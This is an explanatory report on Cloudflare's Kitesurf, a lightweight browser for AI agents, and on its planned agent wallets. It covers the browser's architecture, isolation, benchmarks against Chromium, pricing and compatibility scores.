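# Kitesurf, Cloudflare's browser for AI agents, and the wallets launched with it

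## What did Cloudflare release in August 2026, and why?

Kitesurf is a web browser for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a person's task by taking actions such as opening pages or filling in forms. Cloudflare, an American company whose network sits between websites and their visitors, released it in beta on 6 August 2026. Two days earlier, the company had announced Cloudflare Wallets, from which agents will be able to pay for online services, and cloudflare.pay, a system of readable names that sellers can use to identify whose agent is calling.

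The browser and the wallets are separate products. Kitesurf loads web pages. A wallet will hold stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the US dollar. An agent will spend them by attaching a payment to an ordinary web request, which doesn't require a browser. Neither *Introducing Kitesurf*, by Martinho, Constant and colleagues, nor *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, by Papper, mentions the other product.

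Only the browser worked at launch. Developers could use it for free, within limits on each account. The wallets were still planned, and Cloudflare customers could only reserve a name. The Block's *Cloudflare kicks off stablecoin wallet rollout for AI agents* (2026) reported that funding and payments would come later. A Fortune article from the same day, *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026), used the present tense to describe how a user fills a wallet by bank transfer and lets an agent spend from it, although neither was possible yet.

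### Cloudflare, and the browsers it rents out

Most people use Cloudflare without noticing. When a website's owner signs up, visitors' requests go to Cloudflare's network first. Cloudflare filters out attacks, answers what it can from stored copies of the pages, and passes the rest on to the owner's server. Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe the company in *Building an open Agentic Internet* as sitting "between billions of humans and the sites they visit". Cloudflare also sells site owners tools to detect and block automated visitors, which makes it an unusual company to offer a browser for AI agents.

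Cloudflare also rents out computing. Its Workers service runs customers' code on Cloudflare's own machines around the world, in small sealed-off environments called isolates, which are much lighter than a full browser process. A second service, Browser Run, rents out browsers. When a customer's program requests one, Cloudflare starts it, and the program controls it over the Internet, doing what a person would do with a mouse and keyboard. These browsers are headless, meaning they have no window. Before Kitesurf, Browser Run offered only Chromium, the open-source engine behind Google Chrome, and Chromium is still the default.

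An agent can do some of its work without a browser. A program can download the file at a web address directly, and for a plain article that file may hold all the text. But many sites send a nearly empty file with JavaScript code that builds the page after it arrives, so software that does not run the code misses content such as prices or an order form. An agent may also have to act on the page. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) lists the usual jobs as moving through a site, reading it, filling in forms, extracting data and taking screenshots. Agents often work in a loop in which the browser takes a screenshot, the model picks the next click, and the browser performs it.

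Cloudflare illustrated this in April with an agent that looked up hotel prices in Kyoto on Google Hotels. In another demonstration, an agent searched Amazon for an orange lava lamp and compared the options, then handed the session to a person because Amazon required a sign-in to complete the purchase. At the same time, Cloudflare added ways for customers to watch an agent's session live, take it over, and replay a recording afterwards. It also raised the number of browsers a customer could run at once from 30 to 120, saying that customers had asked for more.

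### Why build another browser?

According to Martinho and colleagues, people at Cloudflare had asked every few months for years whether the company should write its own browser. Each time they dropped the idea, because the work was very hard and the problems it would solve were not distinctive enough. By the spring of 2026, Workers had matured enough to support something as complicated as a browser, and the growth of AI agents had created demand for a different kind of browser. The team wrote its first code in May and released the beta twelve weeks later, and it says AI coding agents played a key part in that speed.

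They object to the cost of running Chromium. Its developers made it for people, who want tabs, themes, extensions, smooth scrolling and bookmarks that sync between devices. None of that helps a program, and the whole engine uses a lot of memory and processor time. This hardly matters to one person with one laptop, but a business that runs thousands of agents, each with its own copy of the browser, needs that memory and processor time for every copy. Martinho and colleagues call this "prohibitively expensive" and argue that the expense keeps many uses of AI off large parts of the web.

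They therefore started from what a model can use. The main concern is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and that its provider usually charges for, so a short, well-structured version of a page is more useful than a beautiful one. The agent can normally still read a column that is slightly out of place. Security priorities also change, because an attacker can plant text in a page to mislead the model.

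In Cloudflare's own tests, taking a screenshot used about 271 mebibytes of memory in Chromium and 58 in Kitesurf. Leaving out tabs and themes can hardly explain a gap that large, because headless Chromium already runs without a window. Kitesurf also does less than Chromium. It cannot play video or draw 3D graphics, it tolerates imperfect layout, and it suits short tasks better than long logged-in sessions. Cloudflare gives no figures for its wider claim that the cost of running Chromium keeps cheaper AI applications off much of the web. The claim is plausible for high-volume work such as reading thousands of pages a day, but for an agent that books one hotel, the model's fees may well matter more than the browser's.

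Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in smaller browsers. They let it run more sessions on the same machines, which Martinho and colleagues say lowers costs for both the company and its customers.

Other developers had reached a similar view of Chromium before Cloudflare did. TechRepublic's *Cloudflare Launches Kitesurf, a Lightweight Browser Built for AI Agents* groups Kitesurf with two other lightweight browsers for automation, Lightpanda and Obscura. Cloudflare's first prototype was an attempt to run Obscura on Workers. TechRepublic also notes that OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would be interested in buying Chrome if regulators forced Google to sell. This is weaker support for a new engine, and arguably evidence against one, because OpenAI wanted to build its AI browser on Chrome.

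### The reasons for the wallets

The wallets are meant to solve a different problem. Papper says that when an agent tries an unfamiliar API, a service that other programs call, it reaches a login page made for people. Someone has to add a payment method and create a key before the agent can work out how to use the service. Agents often hand the whole job back to their users at this point, so a user who wants to compare twenty services has to do it themselves. Papper attributes the problem to agents having no lasting identity to register with and no means of their own to pay.

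A wallet with a spending cap is meant to let agents pay, and cloudflare.pay is meant to identify them. A company's research agent might have a name such as research.example.cloudflare.pay, which links it to the Cloudflare account behind it. The name is optional. In remarks that Verdict printed, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, made the case from the seller's side, saying that when an agent turns up, "you need to know who sent it".

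In July, Cloudflare had announced the Monetization Gateway, which gives agents with wallets something to buy by letting site owners charge them for each request. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* lists web pages, datasets, APIs and tools for AI models as things to sell. The reasoning is that advertising pays for much of the web, but agents don't look at ads. Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, told Roberts that "the internet needs a different business model."

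Cloudflare presents the browser and the payment tools as parts of one plan. Galilee and colleagues want a web that agents can read, search, operate and pay for. They list Kitesurf under reading, and the wallets and the gateway under paying. The plan explains why Cloudflare announced them in the same week, but it doesn't build payments into Kitesurf.

### Timeline, and what works in December 2026

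Jones, Samborski and Liao, in *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, list the wallets and Kitesurf as separate items on separate days. The main events of the year were these:

- 15 April 2026: Cloudflare renamed its Browser Rendering service Browser Run and added features for AI agents.
- 1 July: Cloudflare opened a waiting list for the Monetization Gateway.
- 4 August: Cloudflare announced Cloudflare Wallets and cloudflare.pay, and began to take reservations for names.
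- 6 August: Cloudflare released Kitesurf as a free beta inside Browser Run.
- 28 September: Cloudflare announced a Kitesurf update in *The road to the agentic browser* (2026), adding support for WebMCP, a draft standard by which a page offers an agent named actions.
- 30 September: Cloudflare opened the Monetization Gateway's closed beta to applications from sellers in the United States, as it announced in *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026).
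- 13 November: Cloudflare announced the release of Kitesurf's source code in *Kitesurf is now open source* (2026).

The browser has progressed more than the wallets since August. Cloudflare published Kitesurf's code three months after promising to, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Open-Sources its Kitesurf Browser Engine for AI Agents* (2026), so anyone can now inspect it and run a copy. In its November changelog, Cloudflare described the browser as "experimental and under heavy development". The company still directs customers to Chromium for video, long logged-in sessions, and sites that run certain checks to tell people from bots, according to its documentation page *Kitesurf*.

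The payment gateway is in a closed beta for eligible buyers and sellers based in the United States, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*. Rohin Lohe, a product manager at Cloudflare, told Grigera Naón that the company planned to make the gateway widely available by early 2027.

The wallets appear to have had no public release. In its August press release, quoted by The Defiant, Cloudflare promised funding and wallets for agents "in the coming months", and in its blog's summary of the announcement it wrote that wallets "will provide" agents with payments. Customers can reserve one name per account for free. They also get a place on the notification list for wallets and a web page that shows the name. Cloudflare warned in its documentation of 19 August that a reserved name did not yet let anyone send, receive or hold money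 and did not guarantee a wallet later.

### Who will use them first

Cohen told Roberts that the first buyers are likely to be developers with technical skills and AI companies that want data. Consumers would follow once Cloudflare or others had built shopping agents that are easy to use. Roberts adds that regulators would have to write rules for such commerce, and that merchants and payment companies would have to learn to deal with fraud.

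Her reasoning is based on the size of the purchases. News sites and data providers sell subscriptions largely because people dislike paying repeatedly for small items. An agent can make hundreds of separate payments during a task without that reluctance, so a seller can offer a single article or one row of data for pennies. The customers for these goods are people who build software, while a household shopping for shoes gains little from being able to pay a fraction of a cent.

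The products fit this forecast so far. Using Kitesurf for real work requires an access key and some code. Casual visitors can use only a public test page, which displays the page at whatever address they type in. Papper's examples for the wallets are an agent with $10 to spend on trying out APIs and an employee with $100 a week for running AI models. The first sellers on the gateway include Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, the AI company Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits, a social network for investors. Cloudflare describes what they sell as tokens, APIs and tools for AI models. This is only mild support for Cohen, since Cloudflare chose whom to build for and whom to admit to the beta.

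Some competitors are targeting consumers sooner than Cloudflare. A week before Cloudflare's announcement, the payments firm MoonPay introduced PayBox, a wallet for nontechnical users of Claude or OpenAI's products.

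## How was Kitesurf built, and how does it load a page?

Cloudflare based its first prototype of Kitesurf on Obscura, a lightweight browser written in the programming language Rust. Obscura needs neither Chrome nor Node.js, the program that usually runs JavaScript outside a browser. That made it a promising candidate for Workers, whose isolates cannot start desktop programs such as Chromium. These isolates can run only JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format into which developers can translate code from languages such as Rust.

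After someone at Cloudflare came across Obscura and got colleagues interested, the team tried to move it to Workers using an AI coding agent. Martinho and colleagues write that the first attempt didn't work very well. They then gave the agent a solid plan and a clear definition of success, detailed enough for it to keep working in a loop and ask questions when needed. This produced a prototype that ran, though only "barely", and they went on to build a full browser.

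### What the coding agents did

The team used the Web Platform Tests to guide the coding agents. Browser makers share this suite, and each test checks one small behavior against the published standards. An agent can change some code, run the relevant tests and find out at once whether the change worked. People designed the architecture, chose which features the agents would work on and in what order, and reviewed the agents' approaches.

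A browser can pass these tests and still fail on real websites, which combine thousands of such behaviors. So the team also wrote scripts that carry out several steps on a real site, using Puppeteer, a library for controlling browsers. Each script runs in both Kitesurf and Chromium, the browser the team was trying to move away from, and the test system compares the results, including screenshots from every step.

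The project's twelve-week schedule is a poor measure of what coding agents can do, because Martinho and colleagues don't say how much of the code the agents wrote, how many people worked on the project or what the agents cost to run. A browser also suits coding agents unusually well, because few other software projects start with such a detailed description of success. The developer Flavio Copes points out in his walkthrough, *Kitesurf: Cloudflare's browser built for AI agents*, that hundreds of thousands of standards tests already exist for browsers.

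Cloudflare had also just finished some of the groundwork. In March, its post *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (2026) announced Dynamic Workers, a way to start new isolates on demand. Martinho and colleagues say that Kitesurf would have been impossible without Dynamic Workers. In April, Cloudflare's *Making Rust Workers reliable* (2026) described a fix for a problem in which a single serious error in Rust code on Workers could break the whole running instance.

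### The borrowed parts

Much of Kitesurf comes from existing open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *You can now self-host Kitesurf, Cloudflare's open-source browser for AI agents*, lists the main packages in the published code:

| Package | What it does in Kitesurf |
|---|---|
| Blitz | Reads the HTML, works out where each element goes and paints the page |
| Stylo | Processes CSS, the rules that set a page's fonts, colors and layout |
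| Linebender libraries | Arrange text and draw two-dimensional graphics |
| Krilla | Produces PDF files |
| Boa | Runs the JavaScript that Workers cannot run directly |

Stylo has been used for years as Firefox's CSS engine. Blitz is much newer and was about two and a half years old when Kitesurf came out. Obscura, which is not on the list, supplied the idea and the starting point for the prototype, according to Martinho and colleagues.

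All five are written in Rust, which the team preferred wherever it was available. Developers can also compile C and C++ programs to WebAssembly, often with Emscripten, a tool that imitates the environment those programs expect. This imitation can make the result large and slow. The team instead translated Rust code directly to WebAssembly with a tool called wasm-bindgen.

Kitesurf does not use Chromium, but most of a page's own scripts still run on V8, the JavaScript engine that Google wrote for Chrome, because Workers uses V8 for all the JavaScript it runs.

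### Loading a page

Suppose an agent needs a screenshot of a hotel's booking page. It sends its request to the Engine, the only part of Kitesurf that outside programs can contact. The agent can use an ordinary web request for a single job like this one, or the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), a set of commands that programs use to control Chrome, for a longer task. Many existing tools use CDP, including the libraries Puppeteer and Playwright, so developers can use Kitesurf without learning a new tool. Kitesurf supports only some CDP commands so far.

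The Engine also stores the session's state and coordinates the other parts. Martinho and colleagues call it the simplest of Kitesurf's components, despite its name, because the harder work of running and drawing the page happens elsewhere.

The Engine fetches the hotel page's main HTML document and scripts through SandboxOutbound, the only component with access to the network. Style sheets, images and fonts come through SandboxOutbound later, as does any data that the scripts request while they run, such as the room prices. Dynamic Workers enforces this limit on network access, so a malicious script cannot open its own connection.

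Kitesurf checks all traffic in one place, SandboxOutbound, which filters responses and keeps each page's cookies separate. SandboxOutbound also enforces CORS, the web's standard rules on when a script from one site may read data from another. If a request breaks the rules, it returns a 403 ("forbidden") response.

SandboxOutbound also adds headers like those an ordinary browser sends. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a user-agent string, and when Copes queried Kitesurf's public test site, it gave the string for Chrome 145 on Linux.

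A component named PageScript holds the page. Kitesurf starts a new PageScript isolate for every page, and another for an embedded frame that has to run separately from the page around it, such as a payment form from another company. Each isolate starts with no variables left over from earlier pages. Blitz and Stylo read the HTML and CSS, and PageScript uses the result to fill in the DOM, the tree of page elements that scripts can read and change. It then runs the page's scripts in the same isolate. On the hotel's page, the prices and the booking form appear at this point.

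PageScript also runs any WebAssembly on a page. The team demonstrated this by loading a web version of the 1993 game *Doom*.

Kitesurf needs Dynamic Workers because an ordinary Worker runs code that its owner uploaded in advance, while a page's scripts arrive only when the page loads. With Dynamic Workers, a running Worker can start another one and give it code that has just arrived. Cloudflare introduced the feature to run code written by AI models, which is also new each time and unchecked. The company says the isolates that run this code start within milliseconds, 100 times faster than containers, the heavier sealed-off environments that cloud companies commonly use.

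#### Scripts that write scripts

Some pages contain JavaScript that builds text and runs it as code with the `eval` function. Workers does not allow this for security reasons. Kitesurf could not run the new code in another isolate, because the code would have no access there to the page's variables and functions.

To get around this, the team compiled Boa, a complete JavaScript engine, to WebAssembly and runs it inside Workers. Workers directly runs only Boa, which it already permits, and Boa runs the script that Workers forbids.

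The arrangement is slow because it runs one script engine inside another. V8 speeds up ordinary JavaScript by translating the parts that run often into the processor's own instructions. Boa instead works through a script one small operation at a time, and each operation takes many instructions, which V8 has to run as WebAssembly. The slowdown will hardly matter for a short calculation, but a page that does heavy work this way could become very slow.

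Martinho and colleagues admit the solution isn't optimal but say it works well enough for the occasional `eval` they find. Zorz describes Boa as a last resort in the published code, for scripts that cannot run in Dynamic Workers. The team plans to drop it once Workers itself can run `eval`.

#### Drawing the page

The hotel's page now exists as a DOM, but the agent asked for a picture, so the Engine calls `renderFrame()` in the fourth component, PageRenderer. The call uses Cloudflare's built-in system for calls between Workers, which lets the programmer write it as if both parts were in the same program.

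PageRenderer gets a description of the page from PageScript, loads the fonts and images it needs, and works out the color of every pixel. Parley, one of the Linebender libraries, chooses the fonts, turns characters into drawable shapes and breaks the text into lines. PageRenderer then packs the pixels into an image file, or produces a PDF if the agent requested one, and the Engine sends the file back.

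For a task with several steps, the cycle repeats. The agent sends each click to the Engine, the page's scripts respond, and PageRenderer draws the updated page. In one of Copes's trials, a script opened a page on his own site and saved a screenshot in 1.9 seconds. The fonts, images and two-column layout rendered correctly, but Kitesurf did not apply a setting that should have doubled the resolution.

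### Every page is a possible attacker

Martinho and colleagues decided that Kitesurf should treat every page as untrusted, start every session fresh, and give each component access only to what it needs, because an agent's task can lead it to sites its owner has never heard of. People browsing on their own laptops mostly visit sites they trust, so it does little harm if those sites share some of the browser's resources.

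Starting a fresh session takes time. In Cloudflare's own tests, Chromium browsers from a pool it keeps running finished common jobs sooner than Kitesurf did. A fresh session also has no saved logins, which is safer but less convenient for an agent that needs to use somebody's account.

Workers keeps one isolate from reading another's memory, but the developers still have to decide what each component may do, and a mistake in those rules could leak information from one page to another. The barrier between isolates is also lighter than Chromium's usual one. Chromium generally puts different sites into separate operating-system processes, while many isolates can share one process. Sharing a process is a large part of why isolates use few resources, but it also makes Kitesurf depend heavily on V8 and Workers to keep pages apart.

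These measures restrict what a page's code can do. They do little against prompt injection, in which someone plants text to mislead the model, because Kitesurf is meant to pass the page's text to the agent.

### Keeping state in one place

The team put the session's state in the Engine and tried to keep the other parts free of it, because a crash does more damage when the part that crashed held the only copy of some state. State is the data a program has to keep from one moment to the next.

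PageRenderer holds only a temporary cache, so if a drawing job fails or gets stuck, the Engine can shut the renderer down, start another and repeat the call. Cloudflare can also start many renderers when a burst of requests arrives and remove them afterwards, without paying to keep idle ones ready.

PageScript fits the rule less well. Martinho and colleagues call every component except the Engine stateless, but they also describe the PageScript isolate as "long-lived", and it holds the DOM for as long as the page is open. If it crashed when an agent had filled in half of a booking form, Kitesurf could reload the page, but the agent's entries would presumably be lost unless the Engine had kept a copy. The team describes restarting in detail only for the renderer. Cloudflare's documentation goes further and calls the whole browser stateless, which makes sense only if it means that little survives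 after a task ends.

This helps explain why Kitesurf is a poor choice for long logged-in sessions. The Engine is also a weak point, because the team mentions no second copy of a session's state if its Engine fails. A failure hardly matters when the agent is taking a screenshot, since it can ask again. Repeating a request is riskier once the agent has submitted an order, because the site may treat the repeat as a second order.

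### A blank space instead of a crash

Web pages often contain broken code, and some are deliberately hostile. The team decided that such a page should never end the session and should at worst produce a blank picture or a missing element. Each component catches errors at its boundaries with other components, substitutes a safe, empty result, and records enough for a developer to investigate.

The April work on Rust helps explain why the team could set itself such a rule. When a Rust program hits an error it can't handle, it stops, which is called a panic. According to Cloudflare, a panic on Workers used to crash the whole instance, so other work running there could also fail. Cloudflare's engineers added panic recovery to wasm-bindgen, which the Kitesurf team uses. Martinho and colleagues don't mention this fix, but without something like it, a browser written largely in Rust would have had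 trouble keeping sessions running.

For an agent, though, a blank space can be worse than a crash, because a crash makes it obvious that something went wrong. If the notice that a room is sold out fails to appear, the rest of the page may look normal, and the agent may recommend the room. The error is recorded in a log, but the agent's model receives only the page.

To guard against this, Copes recommends deciding in advance what a correct result must contain, such as certain fields or a confirmation message, and retrying in Chromium if anything is missing. He also suggests periodically running the same tasks on a small set of real sites, since both Kitesurf and the sites keep changing. The public test page includes Chrome's developer tools, so a developer can look for error messages and failed requests behind a blank area. These checks add work, and each retry in Chromium reduces the savings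 Kitesurf was supposed to bring.

### Changes since the launch

In its September update, Cloudflare announced better DOM performance, terminal-based rendering and support for WebMCP. Faster DOM handling should help with most tasks, because scripts change the page through the DOM and agents read the DOM to find text and buttons. Terminal-based rendering displays pages in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Many coding agents also work in a terminal, so the feature may suit both them and the people who supervise them.

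When the beta came out, some developers on Reddit asked why the source code wasn't public yet (InfoQ, 2026). Cloudflare released it in November under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets others use and change it. Developers can now check how the isolation works instead of relying on Cloudflare's description.

The code keeps the structure described in August. Copes found separate packages for the Engine, PageScript and PageRenderer, and a fourth, core, that holds the Rust code for layout, painting and the extra JavaScript engine. He also writes that Kitesurf starts a separate Worker for each renderer as well as each page. The August account described on-demand Workers only for pages and embedded frames.

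Running the published version on Cloudflare's network, rather than on one's own computer, requires a paid Workers plan because Kitesurf needs Dynamic Workers to isolate the pages. Browser Run can do simple jobs, such as taking a screenshot, in response to a single web request. The published code doesn't include this feature, so people who run their own copy have to control it through CDP.

They also have to protect it themselves. Customers need an access key to reach Kitesurf in Browser Run, but the published Engine has no login of its own, and Cloudflare tells developers to put an authentication service in front of it. According to Copes, a new copy gets a public web address that is easy to guess. Without authentication, anyone who finds it can browse through it, sending requests that appear to come from the owner's account, and the owner pays for the processor time. He advises turning on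 the protection before uploading the browser, since even a short gap would leave it open to strangers.

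## How does Kitesurf compare with Chromium in cost, speed and compatibility?

In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Kitesurf used much less memory and processor time than Chromium but took nearly twice as long to finish. Martinho and colleagues gave both browsers the same two jobs on the pages at 14 web addresses. One job was taking a screenshot, and the other was HTML extraction, which returns a page's HTML after its scripts have run. The Chromium browsers came from a "warm pool", meaning that Cloudflare had already started them. These are the medians of five runs:

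| Measure | Kitesurf | Chromium | Kitesurf as a share of Chromium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time, screenshot | 380 ms | 1,173 ms | 32% |
| Processor time, HTML extraction | 229 ms | 877 ms | 26% |
| Memory, screenshot | 57.8 MiB | 271.0 MiB | 21% |
| Memory, HTML extraction | 39.4 MiB | 273.7 MiB | 14% |
| Elapsed time, screenshot | 1,148 ms | 637 ms | 180% |
| Elapsed time, HTML extraction | 820 ms | 472 ms | 174% |

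Processor time is the total time used across all the processor's cores, while elapsed time is how long the customer waits. Chromium could use 1,173 milliseconds of processor time in 637 milliseconds of elapsed time by running on several cores at once. Kitesurf used only 380 milliseconds of processor time in 1,148 milliseconds of elapsed time, so it probably spent much of that time waiting, perhaps for files from the network or for one component to respond to another.

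Martinho and colleagues found that Kitesurf took 511 milliseconds longer than Chromium for screenshots and 348 milliseconds longer for HTML extraction. They attribute most of the delay to drawing the page in software and packing the pixels into an image file. But HTML extraction needs no image, so those steps would explain only about a third of the screenshot delay, unless Kitesurf also draws pages when it extracts HTML.

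Chromium used about 270 MiB whether or not it had to produce an image, while Kitesurf needed a third less memory when it didn't. Nugraha (2026), in *Cloudflare Kitesurf*, explains that Chromium uses the resources of a whole browser for any job, whereas Kitesurf uses resources roughly in proportion to the work. Nugraha was writing for eesel AI, which sells AI agents for customer support.

### The pages Cloudflare chose

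According to Nugraha, the 14 addresses include Wikipedia, the forum Hacker News, the developer reference site MDN and three news sites. Another five are versions of TodoMVC, a small to-do app that programmers build in different frameworks to compare the frameworks. Nugraha considers the set a reasonable proxy for extracting an article but a poor one for completing a checkout.

The team had also been measuring some of these pages since the project's first weeks. Cloudflare's *kitesurf · bench* (2026), an internal dashboard dated 13 May, covers ten pages, including Wikipedia, Hacker News and five versions of TodoMVC. The developers had almost three months to improve Kitesurf on them, and it may do worse on pages the team did not measure.

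The May results varied a lot from page to page. A screenshot of Cloudflare's blog took 3,755 milliseconds in Kitesurf and 1,132 in Chromium, but extracting the HTML of Hacker News took almost the same time in both, 1,486 milliseconds in Kitesurf and 1,472 in Chromium. Such differences can't be seen in the August table because it has only medians over all the pages.

Kitesurf seems to have become faster between the two tests. In May, its median screenshot time across the ten pages was about 2,615 milliseconds, more than twice the August figure. Chromium's median also fell, from 936 milliseconds to 637, so some of the improvement probably comes from the different set of pages or changed test conditions.

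Cloudflare doesn't report how many runs failed in August. The May dashboard omitted a page's time only if every run had failed, so a page that worked once in five tries could still show a normal result. Cloudflare also doesn't measure how often an agent completes a task with each browser, or how many tokens the model has to read. Cloudflare built Kitesurf partly to save tokens, but using less memory doesn't shorten a page's text.

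### How many screenshots could one machine take?

If memory were the only limit, Kitesurf would complete about 2.6 times as many screenshots per second as Chromium on the same machine, even though each one takes longer. A machine with 8,192 MiB of memory for screenshots would fit about 30 Chromium jobs at once (8,192 ÷ 271.0) or 141 Kitesurf jobs (8,192 ÷ 57.8), which is 4.7 times as many. Each Chromium job finishes in 0.637 seconds, so the machine would complete about 47 screenshots a second. Each Kitesurf job takes 1.148 seconds, so it would complete about 123.

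A real machine would run out of processor time before memory. At those rates, Chromium would need about 55 cores and Kitesurf about 47, but a machine with so little memory usually has only a few. With four cores, Chromium could take at most about 3.4 screenshots a second and Kitesurf about 10.5. Kitesurf's advantage is then 3.1 to 1, slightly larger than in the calculation based on memory.

Memory matters more when an agent keeps a page open while its model generates the next action, because the browser does little work but still uses memory. The benchmark doesn't cover this case. Nugraha added up the readings in a picture Cloudflare published of a live Kitesurf session on Wikipedia and got 69.5 MB. That is more than Kitesurf used for a screenshot in the benchmark and about a quarter of what Chromium used for one, but Chromium may also need more memory in a live session.

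The calculation ignores the memory that Chromium's warm pool uses while its browsers wait for work. Counting it would favor Kitesurf. The calculation also ignores failed pages. If an agent tries every page in Kitesurf first and repeats the failures in Chromium, each page uses 380 milliseconds of processor time, plus another 1,173 if it fails. This saves processor time unless more than about two-thirds of the pages fail. It never saves waiting time, because a page that fails in Kitesurf takes 1,785 milliseconds in all, and the agent also has to notice the failure.

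### What customers pay

Cloudflare appears not to have announced when Kitesurf's free beta will end or what it will cost afterwards. The rates for Chromium in Browser Run give some idea of what customers might pay. According to Cloudflare's *Pricing* page, the paid Workers plan includes ten browser hours a month, and each further hour costs $0.09. Customers who control a browser directly, for example through Puppeteer, also pay $2.00 for each concurrent browser beyond ten, averaged over the month. For single jobs such as screenshots, customers pay only for browser hours.

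In its documentation, Cloudflare says memory and processor time "drive your bill". Nugraha objects that neither appears in the price list, which charges by the hour of elapsed time. At the benchmark's speeds, a million screenshots would take about 177 browser hours in Chromium and 319 in Kitesurf. At $0.09 an hour, ignoring the free allowance, they would cost about $16 in Chromium and $29 in Kitesurf.

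So the browser that uses fewer resources would cost the customer more if Cloudflare charged the same rate for both. Nugraha also puts the difference at almost $13 per million screenshots, but warns that this is only a rough guide because Cloudflare measures time differently in its bills and its benchmark. The savings go to Cloudflare first, and Nugraha expects they could eventually lead to lower prices or higher limits on how many browsers a customer can run.

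Either amount is small next to the likely cost of the AI model. At $1 per million tokens, a model that read 1,000 tokens per screenshot would cost $1,000 for a million screenshots. People who run their own copy of Kitesurf on Workers have more reason to care about its efficiency, because they do pay for processor time.

### What the compatibility scores mean

Cloudflare reports compatibility using the Web Platform Tests, the suite that guided its coding agents. The test project aims to assure web developers that their sites will work across browsers without extra workarounds. Kitesurf passed more than 215,000 tests at launch. By 24 August, Cloudflare put the number at over 235,000. This is the newest published score, and Cloudflare's documentation still gave it in mid-November.

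Progress had been uneven before that. Nugraha notes that the count in Cloudflare's chart stayed near 176,000 for about five weeks in June and July and then jumped, which suggests that the team finished whole areas of the standards in batches.

These numbers are counts of subtests, the individual checks within a test. A test is usually one file and may contain a single subtest or more than a thousand. For example, one file on Cloudflare's *kitesurf · WPT* dashboard tests how scripts read custom attributes. Kitesurf passes one of its subtests, which checks whether `dataset['fooBar']` returns the value of the attribute `data-foo-bar`. In another file, on the headers of web requests, Kitesurf passed the first eight subtests and failed the ninth, so the whole file counts as a failure.

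Counting subtests gives a few large files a lot of weight. In a run history from May, Cloudflare (2026) lists 24 files with a total of 1,605 subtests, 1,420 of them in one file about the class names of page elements. Between two runs on 5 May, the number of subtests passed rose from 814 to 1,411, although Kitesurf fully passed no additional files.

Servo, another browser engine written in Rust, also has a score that avoids this problem. Its *WPT Pass Rates* page gives each file a score between 0 and 1 based on the share of its subtests that pass, so a file with a thousand subtests counts as much as a file with ten.

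Cloudflare doesn't publish a total number of subtests to compare with the 235,000. A fixed total is hard to give because results archives generally count only subtests that some browser has run. The published count shows that Kitesurf improved over the summer, but nobody can turn it into a percentage of the whole suite.

Cloudflare does give percentages for eight areas:

| Area | What it covers | Subtests passed |
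|---|---|---|
| Selection | Selecting text on a page | 99% |
| Encoding | Converting stored bytes into characters | 99% |
| DOM | The tree of page elements | 97% |
| SVG | Drawings made of lines and shapes | 97% |
| HTML | Page structure, forms and links | 96% |
| CORS | Rules for reading data from other sites | 95% |
| XHR | An older way for scripts to request data | 95% |
| URL | Reading and building web addresses | 83% |

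The table has no figure for CSS, although Martinho and colleagues name it among the areas with good coverage. CSS matters to an agent that works from screenshots because it determines where a button appears and whether a warning is visible. It's also unclear whether the percentages include every test in an area. Cloudflare's *Kitesurf WPT report* (2026), dated 5 June, covers only 226 test files. Kitesurf passed 157 of them, and the team had set the test system to skip ten.

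### Why a shop's page may still fail

Some of the failures in June involved features that online shops use. Kitesurf failed 121 of 132 subtests in a file that tested clicks on nested checkboxes, buttons and links. It also lacked the shadow DOM, which lets developers isolate part of a page, such as a custom menu, from the rest. The team may well have fixed these problems by the launch two months later, since the published scores rose sharply.

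A browser with a high compatibility score can still fail at a checkout, because a purchase depends on many features working one after another. Suppose a checkout needed 100 features, and each had an independent 97 percent chance of working. All 100 would work only about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real pages should do much better, because they mostly use common features, which browser developers tend to fix first. But if the button that confirms an order doesn't work, the agent can't buy anything.

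Cloudflare says Kitesurf correctly renders Wikipedia, Hacker News, TodoMVC, the Cloudflare blog and "much of" the Cloudflare customer dashboard. The list includes no shops, and even a shop page that renders correctly can require a login or a bot challenge, which Kitesurf handles poorly or not at all.

Cloudflare recommends trying a site on the public test page. According to Nugraha, that page stops loading a site after 20 seconds of processor time or 60 seconds of elapsed time, so a heavy page could run out of time there. A useful trial of a shopping site would include choosing a size, adding the item to the basket and checking the total, as well as viewing the product picture.

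### Outside tests and rival browsers

Cloudflare's figures have had little independent checking. The Next Web repeated the performance numbers. Copes tried only one page and did not time Kitesurf against Chromium. Others could repeat at least the speed comparison, because Cloudflare publishes the 14 addresses and customers can switch browsers by changing one setting. Browser Run also reports the browser time used for each request.

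Browser Run's customers can choose between Kitesurf and Chromium, so the two are natural to compare, but Kitesurf's closer rivals are the lightweight browsers Lightpanda and Obscura. Cloudflare hasn't published a test of Kitesurf against either, so it's unclear how much of the saving comes from Kitesurf's own design and how much from doing less than Chromium. By Nugraha's count, Obscura had 22,186 stars in late August on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects to bookmark them, which shows interest rather than quality. Its 16-year-old author learned from Cloudflare's launch post that the company had tried to move Obscura to Workers.

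Kuri, another open-source project, can start and control Chrome or fetch pages without it. It also includes an experimental browser that its developers say is not ready for production use.

Kuri's guidelines forbid claims that Kuri's experimental browser can replace headless Chrome, Obscura or Lightpanda unless a benchmark proves that it supports the same commands and workload. Developers must also disclose whether a benchmark used warm caches, which hold data saved from earlier runs, and cold runs are preferred. Cloudflare meets part of this standard by labeling its Chromium pool as warm, but it published no results for Chromium started from scratch. Those results would be useful to anyone who runs their own browsers without keeping a pool of them ready.

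*Cloudflare Kitesurf alternatives* (eesel AI, 2026), a comparison of ten agent browsers, recommends that customers who run into gaps in Kitesurf try Browser Run's Chromium before looking at other products.

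## How does an agent use Kitesurf, and can it buy from an ordinary online shop?

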